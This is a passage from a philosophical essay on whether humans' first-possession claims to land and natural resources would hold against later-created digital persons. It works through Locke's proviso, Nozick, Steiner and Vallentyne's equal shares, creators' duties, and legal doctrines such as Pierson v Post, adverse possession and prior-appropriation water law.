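The rule about servants applies equally to human and digital employers. If a digital person hires human builders to put up a town on vacant land, she owns the town. Most of the humans who drained the marshes and built the cities were working for somebody else. If they worked for wages, Locke would give the land to their employers, and the great-grandchildren of the men who dug a canal would inherit no claim to its banks. If they were slaves, then by Locke's account their labour was stolen, and any title based on it is suspect. Like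 first occupancy, then, the Lockean case gives humans who own nothing little basis for a claim.

### When the more productive user arrives

Locke denies that a man who fences off common land to farm it takes something from everyone else. He claims that an acre of cultivated land yields at least ten times as much as an acre left to nature, so someone who lives off ten cultivated acres instead of a hundred wild ones may "be said, to give ninety acres to Mankind". He thinks the true ratio is nearer a hundred to one, and asks whether a thousand acres of uncultivated America give their inhabitants as much as ten acres of equally fertile land in Devonshire.

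Locke's argument leads easily to the conclusion that the English may take land in America. He says that land which a people neither uses nor could use remains common to all, and that great tracts of it are left where the inhabitants have not joined others in using money. In *Rediscovering America* (1993), the historian of political thought James Tully argues that Locke defined property so that Native Americans' customary uses of land would not count as owning it, and that his definitions served to justify dispossessing them. Tully points out that Locke was directly involved in colonial affairs. He worked as secretary to the proprietors of the Carolina colony, later served on the Board of Trade, and invested in a company that traded in slaves.

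Historians dispute how far Locke meant his argument to justify taking Native land. Brian Smith (2018), in *One Body of People*, challenges the widespread belief that Locke supported taking it because its inhabitants used it wastefully. *John Locke on Native Right, Colonial Possession* argues that Locke was fully aware when he wrote that Native Americans farmed and that colonists bought land from its Native owners. The dispute matters less here, because digital persons could use the argument whatever he intended.

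Suppose a human family farms ten acres and gets ten units of benefit from them each year, while a digital settlement on the same land would get a thousand. Human farming would need a thousand acres to produce that much, so by Locke's way of counting, the settlement would be giving 990 acres to mankind. The settlement's advantage over the farm is a hundred to one, the same ratio Locke gives for Devonshire over America, but here the humans are in the position of the Native Americans.

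A Lockean can resist the conclusion that the settlement may take the farm. Locke's test for waste is whether the produce goes unused, and he does not say that a skilled farmer may evict a clumsy one. If the family harvests its crop and eats or sells it, no part of the farm is waste, however little it yields by digital standards. Locke also says that a man who had equally good land available "ought not to meddle" with what somebody else had improved. But this protects the family most clearly while other land is available. Once there is none, a digital person can appeal to the proviso.

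The 990 acres are also less of a gift than they seem. Locke wanted to show that someone who encloses vacant land does not harm other people, since he needs less land than before and produces more. If the settlement drives out the family and keeps the thousand units, the family has lost its farm and gained nothing. The figure supports a settlement on empty land, because a digital population that can flourish on ten acres leaves far more for others than a human population that needs a thousand. Locke had heard that in Spain a man could plough neglected land without title to it, and that his neighbours were grateful for the extra corn. He did not rest his case on this story, but digital persons who moved into an abandoned district and sold useful things to the people nearby could tell a similar one.

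Law provides a further defence of human ownership. Locke denies that anyone may enclose an English common without the other commoners' consent, because the common belongs to the country or the parish by agreement. In societies with governments, he says, positive law determines who possesses land. A Lockean can therefore hold that an empty valley in Norway belongs to the Norwegians, even if nobody has ever ploughed it. Digital persons might object that they agreed to nothing. But if using money amounts to tacit consent to unequal holdings, as Locke claims, then a digital worker who accepts wages in dollars has consented too. This is not very convincing, since she may have no other way to pay for the electricity that keeps her running, but it is no more convincing when Locke says it about a landless human labourer. The defence also depends on humans keeping control of the government.

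The human claim is probably weakest for land that humans value because nobody has worked it. Locke says that land "left wholly to Nature" is rightly called waste, and that its benefit amounts to almost nothing. By that standard, national parks and old forests are easier to claim than car parks. Nozick asks whether someone could acquire untouched land by studying its ecology from an aeroplane, and George Smith asks the same about an environmentalist who fences off a beautiful place and leaves it alone. Smith thinks social conventions have to settle such questions, in which case a great deal depends on whose conventions apply. A hunter uses a forest when he tracks deer through it, but Locke, who came from a farming country, still counted the forest as waste. Digital persons might likewise regard pasture as idle because it has no computers on it.

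### First use instead of best use

Some modern libertarians avoid this danger by dropping the comparison of yields. They call their principle homesteading, which Alabbar and Block define as being the first to use an unowned object. They separate the question of who acquired a thing from that of which owner would use it most efficiently. The use still has to be of the right kind, so you can acquire a field by sowing and tilling it but not by walking across it. Someone who dips a bucket into a river owns only the water in the bucket.

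Under the homesteading rule, the digital settlement has no claim to the family farm, even if it would use the land a million times more productively. The rule has no spoilage limit, so the family may let the land lie idle. Homesteading therefore protects existing human owners better than Locke's theory does, but it also gives digital persons the same power as humans to acquire whatever is still unowned. Alabbar and Block remark that it would be arbitrary to write "human beings" into the definition of private property. They do not discuss digital minds, but by their reasoning a digital person could homestead an asteroid.

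Homesteaders would also have to reject the territory claim that humans may keep whole regions closed to digital persons. Alabbar and Block endorse the principle that someone who cannot sell a thing does not really own it. On this view, a law that stopped human farmers from selling to digital buyers would take away part of the farmers' property.

A reader of the libertarian legal theorist Stephan Kinsella's blog asked him whether it is unfair that people born earlier could claim land while the world was still fairly empty. Kinsella replied that it is not, because nothing can be used unless somebody uses it first, and the first user thereby has a better claim than others. Those who come later, he wrote, "have to survive by trade and productivity". He quotes the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who argues that if latecomers had an equal right to everything, nobody could do anything without first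 asking people who do not yet exist, and everyone would die waiting.

Hoppe's argument shows that people must be free to use things before latecomers arrive to give their consent, but not that they must be free to keep those things forever. A rule that let early users live off the land but required them to make room for latecomers would also have kept them alive. Homesteaders may have good reasons to prefer permanent titles, such as the security owners need to build and invest. But that would be an argument from consequences, and a digital settlement could reply by pointing to the consequences of leaving so much land with less productive owners.

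One commenter on Kinsella's post saw a possible problem if the population grows quickly while the amount of land stays fixed, which is roughly what would happen if digital persons could copy themselves at will. He expected prices to rise until many owners decided to sell, but rising prices would shut out humans who have no land.

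## What do first takers owe to people who come later, including people they create?

Locke's proviso says that working a piece of land makes it yours only if you leave "enough, and as good" for others. A digital person created after every useful place already has an owner could object that nobody left anything for her, so the owners hold their land wrongly. Whether she is right depends on what the proviso requires, and philosophers who accept some version of it disagree widely about that.

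### When the land runs out

In *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke compares taking land with drinking from a river. One man's long drink does not harm the next man, who still has the whole river. Likewise, a farmer who fences a field while plenty of good land remains "does as good as take nothing at all". Locke claimed that the world still had enough land for double its inhabitants. About 600 million people were alive then, and more than 8 billion are alive now.

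If the proviso is a strict condition on ownership, even the first person to take land broke it. Nozick calls the first person who finds nothing left to take Z. Y took the last free plot, so Y broke the proviso. But if Y could not rightfully take that plot, then X, who took the one before it, had already left Y with nothing he could rightfully take, so X broke the proviso too. The same reasoning applies to W and everyone before him, back to A, who took the first plot.

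A digital population would make this worse for human owners. Even if every living human had a plot, copying would sooner or later produce a Z, someone with no land left to claim, and her arrival would show that no permanent title had ever been valid. Her complaint would be justified, but she would not get any land, because digital persons could not acquire permanent titles either.

Jeremy Waldron argued in 1979 that Locke did not mean the proviso as a strict condition. *The Second Treatise of Government* gives a labourer an exclusive right to what he has worked on, "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others". Waldron reads "at least" as marking a case in which the title is clearly good, while allowing that it can be good in other cases. He also thinks a strict condition would defeat Locke's purpose. Locke held that God wants people to survive, but under a strict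 condition nobody could rightfully eat during a famine, because there would not be enough for everyone, and all would starve. If Waldron is right, digital latecomers cannot object to human titles merely because the land has run out, and any claim they have must rest on their need.

### Worse off than what?

Nozick keeps the proviso but weakens it. Y wrongs Z only if she can no longer freely use things that she could have used before and nothing makes up for the loss. Merely ending her chance to own land does not wrong her. Nozick therefore compares Z's situation with how she would fare if nobody had turned anything into private property. This standard is easy to meet, since a person without land in a modern country can buy bread, while few of us could feed ourselves if nobody could fence a field. Nozick thought that a free market would not in fact violate the proviso.

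It is unclear what a digital person's situation should be compared with when we ask whether she has a complaint against first takers. It seems fairer to start from the fact that she exists, and ask how she would do if the sunlight, metals and empty land around her were free to use, than to compare her life with a world where nobody had ever owned anything. That world would probably have no chip factories or power grids, so she would not exist. Any life worth living would then count as a gain, and she would have no complaint however little she got. The same argument would apply to most humans alive today, who would not exist if nobody had ever farmed, and a slaveholder could use it to tell a child born on his plantation that she owes her life to slavery.

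On that comparison, some digital persons would have a strong complaint. Nozick's bar is low because a human alone in a wilderness has a hard life. A community of digital persons with a few robots might turn an unowned desert into power stations and computers within a few years, so owners who kept them out would leave them much worse off. A digital person with no robots and no friends could do nothing with a free desert, so her complaint would be weak even though she needs help most.

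Nozick also says that every title carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso. If a man owns one of several water holes in a desert and all the others dry up, he may not charge whatever he likes for water. A series of purchases can also break the proviso, even if each one is harmless. So if digital persons bought farmland from one willing seller after another until no human could afford to eat, Nozick would limit what the buyers could do with their land. The limit would apply because the purchases had made humans worse off, even if the digital persons had been there first.

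The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected in 1976 to the idea that people can acquire property rights without anyone else's agreement. Before anyone owns a field, everybody may walk across it and pick its berries. The first owner ends that freedom for everyone else without asking them. Bruenig (2012), in *Robert Nozick, paternalist hater of liberty*, makes the same objection more bluntly, writing that the owner extinguishes other people's liberty "unilaterally and at the barrel of a gun". Cheap bread grown on the field may be worth more to those people than the berries, but they did not agree to the exchange.

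A digital person's complaint about lacking this freedom does not fail just because the land was fenced before she existed and so nobody took the freedom from her. If it did, a human born without land would have no complaint either, and people could wipe out the complaints of everyone born later by fencing everything early.

### Whether latecomers come out ahead

David Schmidtz, another philosopher of property, thinks that critics of first appropriation treat the world as a fixed stock of goods that early people use up. Land left open to everyone rarely stays as good as it was. On a shared pasture, each herder gets the full benefit of grazing one more cow but bears only part of the damage, so together the herders ruin the pasture. Leaving enough and as good for later people may therefore require someone to take ownership of the land. Schmidtz also doubts that arriving first was such good luck.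 He points to the English settlers who reached Jamestown in 1607, many of whom starved.

In an essay on the Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog, Mack similarly argues that people almost always gain more when others turn raw materials into useful things than they would by getting hold of the materials first.

The reply has some force against digital persons. They would arrive to find mathematics, chips and a power grid already in place, and would avoid the hardships that settlers faced at Jamestown. But someone with no land shares in the gains from ownership mainly by selling her work. If copying drove wages down to a machine's running costs, as Shulman and Bostrom warn, landowners would get most of the gains. Schmidtz gives a good reason for land to have owners, but that reason is compatible with making owners pay something to people without land.

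Clark Wolf argued in 1995 that the Lockean proviso limits what present owners may do with resources that future generations will need. Many libertarians doubt that people who do not exist yet have rights at all. Steiner and Vallentyne's *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (2009) describes someone who sets a bomb today that is certain to kill a person who will come into existence tomorrow. Arguably, he wrongs her even though she had no rights when he set it.

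The dispute matters most between people whose lives never overlap. But digital persons would live alongside the humans who own the Earth and would have rights against them from their first day, so humans could not get around the proviso by dividing everything among themselves just before digital persons came into existence.

### Equal shares

Steiner and Vallentyne think latecomers can demand more than Nozick allows. Like Risse, they think everyone has some kind of equal claim to natural resources because nobody made them. On their version of the proviso, you may take an unowned resource only if this does not disadvantage anyone whose opportunity to use natural resources is less valuable than it would be under an equal division. You can take more than your share if you make up the difference to others with money or other goods. Michael Otsuka defends a similar rule, under which the members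 of each generation must ensure that resources at least as valuable as those they acquired become unowned again when they die.

Steiner and Vallentyne imagine a world whose natural resources are worth 90 units. If ten people live there, each may take 9 units. When twenty more people arrive, the equal share falls to 3 units, and each of the first ten has to give up the excess or pay for keeping it. They get nothing extra for having been first. (Waldron's later thesis of supersession, that changed circumstances can end a historical claim, has a similar effect by another route.)

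Under the rule, a digital newcomer who owns nothing has a complaint against everyone who holds more than the new equal share. The table shows what would happen to 8 billion humans. The last column divides the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land equally by area, which is a crude approximation because the theory divides by value.

| Digital persons | Humans' combined share | Land for each person |
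|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.9 hectares |
| 8 billion | 50% | 0.9 hectares |
| 792 billion | 1% | 186 square metres |
| About 80 trillion | 0.01% | 1.9 square metres |

Farmers now use about 2,000 square metres of cropland per human. If all land, including Antarctica and the Sahara, were divided equally among humans and 792 billion digital persons, each human's share would be less than a tenth of that. With 80 trillion digital persons, it would be about 2 square metres.

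Humans would do much better if equal shares went to groups rather than individuals. Axel Gosseries tentatively suggested that each generation should get an equal part of the world's resources, however many people belong to it. If humans and digital persons each counted as one group, humans would keep half the resources even beside 792 billion digital persons, and each human would have 99 times as much as each digital person. This is one way to argue for a fixed human share. Steiner and Vallentyne reject the principle because they think justice holds between individuals. There is also no obvious reason to count only two groups. Digital persons from a thousand designers might say that they are a thousand groups and claim a thousand shares, leaving humanity with one.

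A better argument for humans is that the same resources do less for them than for digital persons. Steiner and Vallentyne note that some versions of the proviso take account of people's bodies, so someone with bad kidneys can claim more external resources than someone with good ones. Compared with digital persons, all humans are like the person with bad kidneys. As with Risse's standard of need, if each human could claim a hundred times as much as each digital person, humans would get about half of everything alongside 792 billion digital persons, but only about 1% alongside 80 trillion.

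Steiner and Vallentyne also consider a weaker proviso based only on a decent share, which might mean enough to meet a person's basic needs. Under this rule, you may always take up to a decent share for yourself, even if others then have less than that. Humans could therefore keep their homes, food and power even if 80 trillion digital persons had nothing. Being first would matter because someone who already had a decent share could keep it even if later arrivals could not get one. The rule could also protect early digital persons against later humans in this way.

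Steiner and Vallentyne accept the decent share only as a minimum. They think that if there were enough resources to give everyone a wonderful life, it would be wrong for one person to ruin most of those resources, even if she left enough for others to live decently. They also mention Eric Roark's proposal that when an equal division would leave everyone worse off than dead, people could take enough for a life worth having, even if others got much less. An equal division among 80 trillion persons might be fatal to humans and comfortable for digital persons, so Roark's exception would not cover humans unless we extended it to cases where an equal division is ruinous for some but not all.

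Equal shares also work differently for people who might never die. If land becomes unowned again when its owner dies, a human's land returns to the pool within a lifetime, while a digital person who runs for ten thousand years keeps hers throughout. Steiner and Vallentyne do not say whether people should have equal opportunities over their whole lives or for each year they live. If the whole life counts, a digital person who expects to live a very long time would get less per year than a human. A digital person whose owner planned to delete her after a week would be entitled to as much in total as anyone else, and could presumably use it to stay alive.

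### Immigrants and children

Under equal shares, a firm that made a billion digital persons overnight would cut every human's share by a ninth. It seems strange that one firm could do this to everyone else. The thirty people in Steiner and Vallentyne's example came into existence through natural forces, whereas digital persons would exist because somebody chose to make them.

In several respects, a newly created digital person is much more like a new child than an immigrant. Like a child, she has no other home, did not ask to come, and adds one to the number of people sharing the Earth. People who want to keep digital persons out may think of them as immigrants. But an immigrant usually has a home already and chooses to leave it, so a country can refuse her without denying that she has a place in the world, though refugees are an exception. Migration also leaves equal shares of the Earth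 unchanged, because the same number of people are dividing the same planet. A digital person who later moves from a server in Ireland to one in Japan is more like an immigrant.

Hardly anyone thinks that a baby has a weaker claim to the Earth than her grandparents because they got here first. One difference between babies and digital persons is that human generations mostly replace each other, while digital persons would come in addition to humans and in much larger numbers. This would make their claims harder to meet, but it does not show that each of them has a weaker claim than a baby.

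Sir Robert Filmer, a 17th-century royalist, made an extreme version of the argument from being first. He argued that God gave the whole world to Adam, the first man, and that kings inherited Adam's authority. Locke replies at length in the first of his *Two Treatises of Government*. He denies that Adam had any property that excluded his descendants "as they should successively grow up into need". Adam had a right to use other creatures because he needed them to live, and his children had the same right for the same reason, even while he was alive. Locke also thinks the first-born has no natural right to the whole inheritance, because the younger children need support just as much.

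Locke was writing about humans, and he thought God had set them above the other animals. But if digital persons are persons who need resources to go on existing, his reply to Filmer seems to count against humans who claim the Earth because they came first, since those humans would be in Adam's position.

Filmer's supporters also argued that a father has absolute power over his children because he gave them life. Locke answers that someone who gives a thing does not always have the right to take it back, and that fathers do not really make their children, since no ploughman knows how to put together a living body. Engineers who build a digital person could claim to have made her in a much fuller sense, although they too may not understand how she works. But Locke's first answer still applies to them, because giving her life does not necessarily give them the right to take it away.

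### Making the maker pay

Locke thinks children have a right to food and care from their parents, and to the comforts of life as far as their parents can afford them. When the parents die, the children inherit what they leave, and the rest of mankind has no claim to it. If a man dies without any relatives, his goods become common again. Locke bases children's rights on their parents' duty to preserve those they bring into the world, who are born too weak to provide for themselves. A digital person might begin life with an adult's abilities, but if she could not pay for electricity she would be about as helpless as an infant.

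Some libertarians who reject the Lockean proviso still accept some duty to the people they create. Kinsella tells latecomers to live by trade and productivity, but he adds that parents have some positive obligations to support a child at first.

Steiner and Vallentyne go further and argue that people who create new persons must give them an equal share of natural resources out of their own. They imagine two people in a world worth 60 units, so that each has a right to 30. If one of them uses up 20 of his units, he cannot demand half of the remaining 40, because he has already used part of his share. If he instead intentionally creates a third person, it would be just as implausible for him to say that everyone now gets 20. His neighbour did nothing to change the number of people, so she keeps her 30. The new person has the same right as anyone else, so he also gets 30, and the creator has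 nothing left.

They assume for simplicity that new people appear as fully formed adults. This is false of humans, but it could be almost literally true of digital persons.

Under this rule, if 8 billion people share the Earth and some of them create digital persons, everyone else keeps one 8-billionth of its natural resources, or about 1.9 hectares if we again divide the land by area, whether there are 8 billion digital persons or 80 trillion. This protection does not depend on being first, because a digital person who has a full share and makes no copies is protected in the same way.

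However, creators could not provide for many digital persons out of their own shares. A creator who gives a full share to one new person has nothing left, and giving 792 billion digital persons a full share each would take 99 Earths. Creators could provide for more if digital persons needed less than humans do to have an equally good opportunity in life. If they needed a hundredth as much, one share could provide for a hundred of them.

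Creators could also pay in money. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's natural resources would rent for $8 trillion a year, so that each of 8 billion shares is worth $1,000 a year. A firm that made a million digital persons would owe them $1 billion a year in total. This would discourage copying that drives wages down to the cost of electricity, because the firm could no longer profit from a worker who earned only a little more than she cost to run. And if she was free to take her money and leave, the firm might decide not to make her.

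### When the maker does not pay

A firm is not a person, so it has no natural share to give. Its owners do, but the law normally protects shareholders from a company's debts. If that protection applied here, people could set up a company, have it make a billion digital persons and let it go bankrupt, and then keep their own natural shares while everyone else lost part of theirs. To prevent this, the law would have to treat at least the people who controlled and profited from the firm as the creators. It would be unreasonable to extend this to everyone whose pension fund held some of the stock.

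Even then, a firm that creates enough digital persons could not provide each of them with a full share. Suppose a company with a million owners and no other assets makes 8 billion digital persons. If the owners give up everything, each new person gets one 8,000th of a human share. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that when creators cannot be made to provide the full share, the duty falls on everyone else, because a person does not lose her rights when her maker fails to provide it. They do not discuss a shortfall this large. But if everyone else has to restore equality, the shares of people who created nobody fall from one 8-billionth to about one 16-billionth, almost exactly what they would be if the digital persons had appeared by accident.

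If the creators of digital persons don't provide for them, other people arguably should, even though this seems unfair to people who did not create anyone. The digital persons did not create anyone either, and if one innocent party has to bear the loss, it is hard to see why it should be the one who has nothing.

People who did not create digital workers may also have benefited from them. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti has argued that societies should share some of the costs of raising children because they arrange for everyone to benefit from the children's later work. If a government used taxes on digital workers to pay human pensions, its citizens could hardly say that the firm that made those workers was solely responsible for them. This reason would not apply to a country that banned digital workers and took nothing from them.

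The hardest case is a digital person who copies herself. By Steiner and Vallentyne's rule, the copy gets the whole share and the original gets nothing, which is odd, since the two are exactly alike except that one was there first. They would probably do better to split the share. The copy remembers deciding to copy herself and agreeing to live on half, so she has much less cause for complaint than a child would. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If she is the same person, she never had a claim to a second share. Locke thought that a person's identity over time depends on her consciousness of her past, which suggests that the copy is the person who decided. But the original is that person too, and after a year apart the two will have different memories and may want different things.

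If a line of copies had to live on its founder's share, digital persons could multiply without taking anything from humans. After ten doublings, each of the 1,024 copies would have less than a thousandth of a share. This seems fair when every copy remembers choosing it, but much less fair when someone else made the copies, or when the founder was so poor that she had to sell copies of herself to pay for her electricity.

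Locke's account of charity offers a middle course between owing latecomers a full share and owing them nothing. In the *First Treatise* he argues that even a man who owned the whole world could not rightfully starve others into obeying him, because God gives nobody that kind of property. A person who has no other way to subsist has a right to enough of another's "surplusage" to keep her from extreme want. Locke compares a rich man who uses another's hunger to make him his vassal to a robber who holds a dagger to a man's throat and offers him death or slavery. A data centre operator who offered a digital person electricity only if she signed away her freedom would be doing much the same.

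The title to support is much smaller than an equal share, and it is limited by what the owner can spare. A human family would not have to give up its own dinner to support digital persons, however many there were. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that population growth could make claims for support "effectively insatiable", and Locke does not say who should get help when the surplus runs out. While there is a surplus, digital persons whose creators went bankrupt would have a claim to be kept running, but not to an equal part of the Earth. Humans who had lost everything would have the same claim to support from rich digital persons, and it would cost more to meet.

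Locke's rule would still leave many people depending on strangers because someone else took a risk that failed. Once the digital persons exist, every remaining option wrongs somebody. To avoid this, a government would have to make creators set aside money to support the digital persons before copying them, much as many governments make drivers buy insurance.

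## Why does the law reward first possession, and do its reasons protect humans?

Locke expects an owner to have worked the land and left enough for others, but courts usually require much less. If two people dispute a thing that neither got from an earlier owner, English and American judges generally apply the rule of first possession, which favors whoever took control of it first. Epstein concedes in *Past and Future* that few people now acquire anything this way. But he adds that a buyer's title is in principle no better than the seller's, so a dispute about ownership can lead back to whoever first took the thing.

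In the best-known case, *Pierson v Post* (1805), Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds on an unowned beach in New York when Pierson, who knew of the chase, killed it and carried it off. Post sued and won before a local justice, but the New York Supreme Court of Judicature reversed the decision. Judge Tompkins held that chasing an animal does not make it yours. Post would have owned the fox if he had trapped it in a net, or wounded it mortally and kept up the chase, because he would then have had it under his control. Tompkins chose this strict test "for the sake of certainty". He thought that if hunters could sue over an animal they had merely seen or flushed out, they would quarrel constantly.

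Judge Livingston dissented. He argued that the public wanted foxes dead because they killed poultry, and that nobody would keep a pack of hounds if a "saucy intruder" could take the fox at nightfall. He would have given the fox to any pursuer with a reasonable prospect of catching it.

Human homes and farms pass Tompkins's test easily. The largest human claims, those to other galaxies, fail it because humans have observed those galaxies but not taken possession of any. They also fail Livingston's test, because nobody has a reasonable prospect of reaching another galaxy soon.

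### What the rule is good for

Rose (1994), in *Property and Persuasion*, argues that taking possession is a kind of public statement, in which the owner has to let anyone who might want the thing know that it is taken. Her example is *Brumagim v. Bradshaw* (1870), a dispute over land that had become part of San Francisco. One side traced its title to George Treat, who had mended a fence across the neck of a peninsula and grazed livestock behind it. The other side answered that people could still reach the peninsula by boat, that the fence had a gap, and that the land was no longer suited to cattle because the city was growing towards it. The court told the jury to consider whether Treat had given the public enough notice of his claim. Clear notice lets people who want the land buy it instead of fighting over it, and keeps them from building on land that belongs to someone else.

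The law's interest in clear notice is a good reason to respect recorded human titles, since a digital person could search a land register faster than any human. But notice has to reach an audience, and Rose points out that courts choose which audience counts. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), lawyers argued that Native Americans had never owned their land because they had not done the things that show ownership. Chief Justice Marshall decided the case on other grounds, but the argument shows how people can lose land when newcomers do not recognize their way of claiming it. If digital persons came to run the registries, they might publish and settle claims within a second, and a human family that checked once a year would be too late to object.

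Epstein's main defense of first possession is that the alternatives are worse. Time puts any number of claims in a single order, so a judge needs only one rule: "Whoever got there first, wins." If land went to the first person to make substantial use of it, people would argue about what counted as substantial, and nobody would own the land in the meantime. If the state handed land out, claimants would spend money on lobbying. Epstein also likes that the rule gives people titles that do not depend on a ruler's whim.

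Haddock replies in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* that any rule that ranks claimants on a single scale will pick out one owner. Giving land to the tallest claimant would do so, and so would giving it to the most recently created. Simplicity is a reason to have some clear rule, but not a reason to prefer the earliest claimant over the latest.

A simpler argument is that nobody has a better claim than the first taker. When a man picks up an acorn in an empty wood, no one else has done anything to get it. This argument is convincing when he picks up the acorn, but less so a century later, when his heirs own the whole wood and face someone with nowhere to live, because her need may be a stronger reason than any they can give.

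The rule can also be wasteful. Suppose an unclaimed mine is worth $100 million, and two equally able firms race to it. Each may be willing to spend up to about $50 million to get there first, so together they could use up the mine's whole value. Friedman, in *Property Rights in Space*, mentions an argument that settlers under the American Homestead Act did something similar, moving onto land to claim it long before it was worth farming. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, develops models of how the waste can be avoided. He distinguishes possession of a whole resource from possession of what someone takes from it at one time. A fisherman who owns only the fish in his net has a reason to catch as many as he can before anyone else does, while the owner of an entire lake can let the fish breed without losing them to others.

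Economists disagree about how common the waste is. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, a study of water rights, finds no basis for waste even in a rush to claim, if people could observe what they were claiming and others recognized their claims.

Races also waste less when everyone can see who will win, because the slower competitors don't enter. If digital miners could reach an asteroid in half the time and at a tenth of the cost, humans would not compete. Little would be wasted, and digital persons would get every asteroid. Avoiding waste is a reason to leave existing human titles alone, but it gives humans no advantage in claiming what is still unowned.

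*Original Assignment of Private Property* notes that people often regard first appropriation as egalitarian because everyone has an equal chance at the start, whatever their class or race. Neither a digital person created in 2090 nor a human born that year will have had a chance at a homestead in Kansas, but the human may inherit from someone who did.

One reason for the rule could turn completely against humans. Bell (2024), in *Title in the Shadow of Possession*, argues that courts sometimes have to recognize the control that people already have in fact, because otherwise property law would cease to matter. This favors humans while they control the land, but it would favor digital persons if they came to run the farms, power stations and police, however that happened. Rose would resist this conclusion because, as she argues in *The Law Is Nine-Tenths of Possession* (2014), possession follows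 superior force only where law is weak or absent, and in court "possession" generally means acting as an owner would. Her argument protects humans as long as the courts do their job.

### A seat in the theatre

In *On Ends*, written in 45 BC, Cicero has a Stoic speaker compare the world to a theatre. The theatre is open to the public, but it is still correct to say that a seat belongs to the person who has taken it. The comparison supports private property but also suggests that it might be limited. Your seat is yours only while you sit in it, you cannot leave it to your children, and people would object if you reserved forty others. Basil of Caesarea, a fourth-century bishop, used the same image against the rich, comparing them to a man who arrives early at the theatre and then keeps everyone else out.

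William Blackstone repeated the comparison in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1766), the most influential account of English law in its day. He thought that in the earliest times a person's right to a thing lasted only as long as he was using it. But English landowners held permanent titles and left them to their sons, and Blackstone admitted he could find nothing in nature to explain why a son should be able to keep others off a field because his father had done so. He remarked that owners prefer not to look back at how they got their land, "as if fearful of some defect in our title", and that it would be troublesome if ordinary people looked into such things too closely. He thought society made titles permanent because people needed peace and had to know they would harvest what they sowed.

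If Blackstone is right, humans gained their right to land by occupying it, but they can bequeath it only because human laws let them. Digital persons with a vote could change those laws without denying anything that first possession established.

Some of the theatre's limits survive in modern law. Abandoned goods are generally open to the next taker. A wild animal that escapes and stays at large long enough belongs to nobody again. Land with no owner usually goes to the state instead, so as the countryside emptied, its land would end up with whoever controls the government.

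Under the doctrine of adverse possession, even a trespasser can become the owner. Rose imagines a stranger who builds a house on her mountain lot, clears the woods and farms there openly for twenty years. If she has not gone to court by then, she loses the land. Epstein thinks a strict principle of first possession would rule this out, because the trespasser profits from a wrong. In his view, courts accept it because witnesses die and documents go missing, which makes recent facts much easier to prove than old ones.

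Adverse possession would help humans whose ancestors seized their land, because it makes a bad title good after a waiting period. It would hurt humans who neglected their land while a digital settlement grew up on it. Humans and digital persons could also dispute the length of the waiting period. A digital person who thought a thousand times faster than a human would experience twenty years as 20,000, and might reasonably ask for a shorter period. Rose notes that the period does not run against children and others who are unable to respond to a trespasser. Humans could claim the same exception if digital business moved too fast for them. Digital persons could claim that they too were unable to object, since they did not exist while human titles were becoming secure.

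Water law in the western United States offers humans a more promising model. In much of the region, the first person to divert water from a river and use it gets a right senior to every later one. Suppose a farm has had a right to 40 units since 1870 and a town has had a right to 60 since 1900. If the river supplies only 50 in a drought, the farm takes its full 40 and the town gets 10. The farm would still get 40 if a million more people moved in downstream, whereas an equal share would shrink with every newcomer. This may be the closest that existing law comes to human priority.

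The farm has to keep using its water, though. If it uses only 25 units for long enough, it can lose its right to the other 15. The law calls this requirement "beneficial use", and for a long time most western states did not count leaving water in a river for fish as beneficial.

By analogy, humans would have a senior right to the land, water and sunlight they use, however many digital persons there were. They would have no right to reserve the unused sunlight of the Sahara. The right would cover only what they were using when digital persons arrived, so if the human population then doubled, the new humans would rank behind the digital persons for anything extra.

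Lawmakers sometimes abandon first come, first served once a thing becomes valuable. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* gives two examples. Anyone could once register any unclaimed internet domain name, but after speculators bought up names that resembled famous trademarks, American courts and then Congress sided with the trademark owners. Street parking is often open to all until a neighbourhood fills up, and then the city reserves it for residents. In both cases, the rules came to favour people with an existing connection over whoever got there first. A rule that favoured residents would probably suit humans, but it would protect digital residents as much as human ones.

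### A convention that keeps the peace

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), denies that there is any natural tie between a person and his land. People come to respect each other's possessions because each sees that he does better if everyone does so. They need not promise anything, just as two men can row a boat together without having made an agreement. Once people want stable possession, they need a rule about who gets what to begin with, and the most obvious one is that everybody keeps what he has. (This is close to Waldron's principle of prior occupancy.)

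Hume thinks that taking a thing first matters because our imagination easily connects the thing with its taker. In his example, two groups of Greek colonists heard that a town had been deserted, and each sent a messenger to claim it. The messengers raced for the gate, and the slower one threw his spear, which stuck in the gate before the other arrived. Hume thinks it is impossible to say who won, because the answer depends on which act strikes the imagination more strongly.

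Biologists and economists have since put Hume's idea into mathematical form. In the hawk-dove game, two animals compete for a prize. A hawk always fights until it wins or is hurt. A dove never fights, and shares the prize with another dove or gives it up to a hawk. An animal using a third strategy, "bourgeois", acts like a hawk if it is the owner and like a dove if it is the intruder.

Suppose that the prize is worth 4, that an injury means a loss of 6, and that everyone is the owner half the time and has an even chance of winning any fight. If everyone plays bourgeois, each gets 4 as an owner and 0 as an intruder, which averages 2. A single hawk among them also gets 4 as an owner, because the intruder gives way. As an intruder she fights an owner who fights back, winning 4 half the time and losing 6 the other half, which averages −1. She averages 1.5 overall, so she would do better to respect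 the convention.

If instead the prize is worth 6 and an injury means a loss of 4, the hawk averages 1 as an intruder and gets 6 as an owner, which averages to 3.5 overall. Those who follow the convention average only 3. In general, the convention holds only if the loss from an injury is greater than the value of the prize.

| Strategy, if everyone else plays bourgeois | Prize 4, injury 6 | Prize 6, injury 4 |
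|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 2 | 3 |
| Hawk | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Dove | 1 | 1.5 |

Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, describe how property can emerge from this game without anyone planning it. Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, notes that many species respect whoever already occupies a territory, and uses a related model to explain why people value things more once they own them. Eswaran and Neary, in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Emergence of Property Rights*, expect evolution to produce possessors who try harder to keep a thing than intruders try to take it. Humans probably have such an instinct, but digital persons would have it only if their designers or their training gave it to them.

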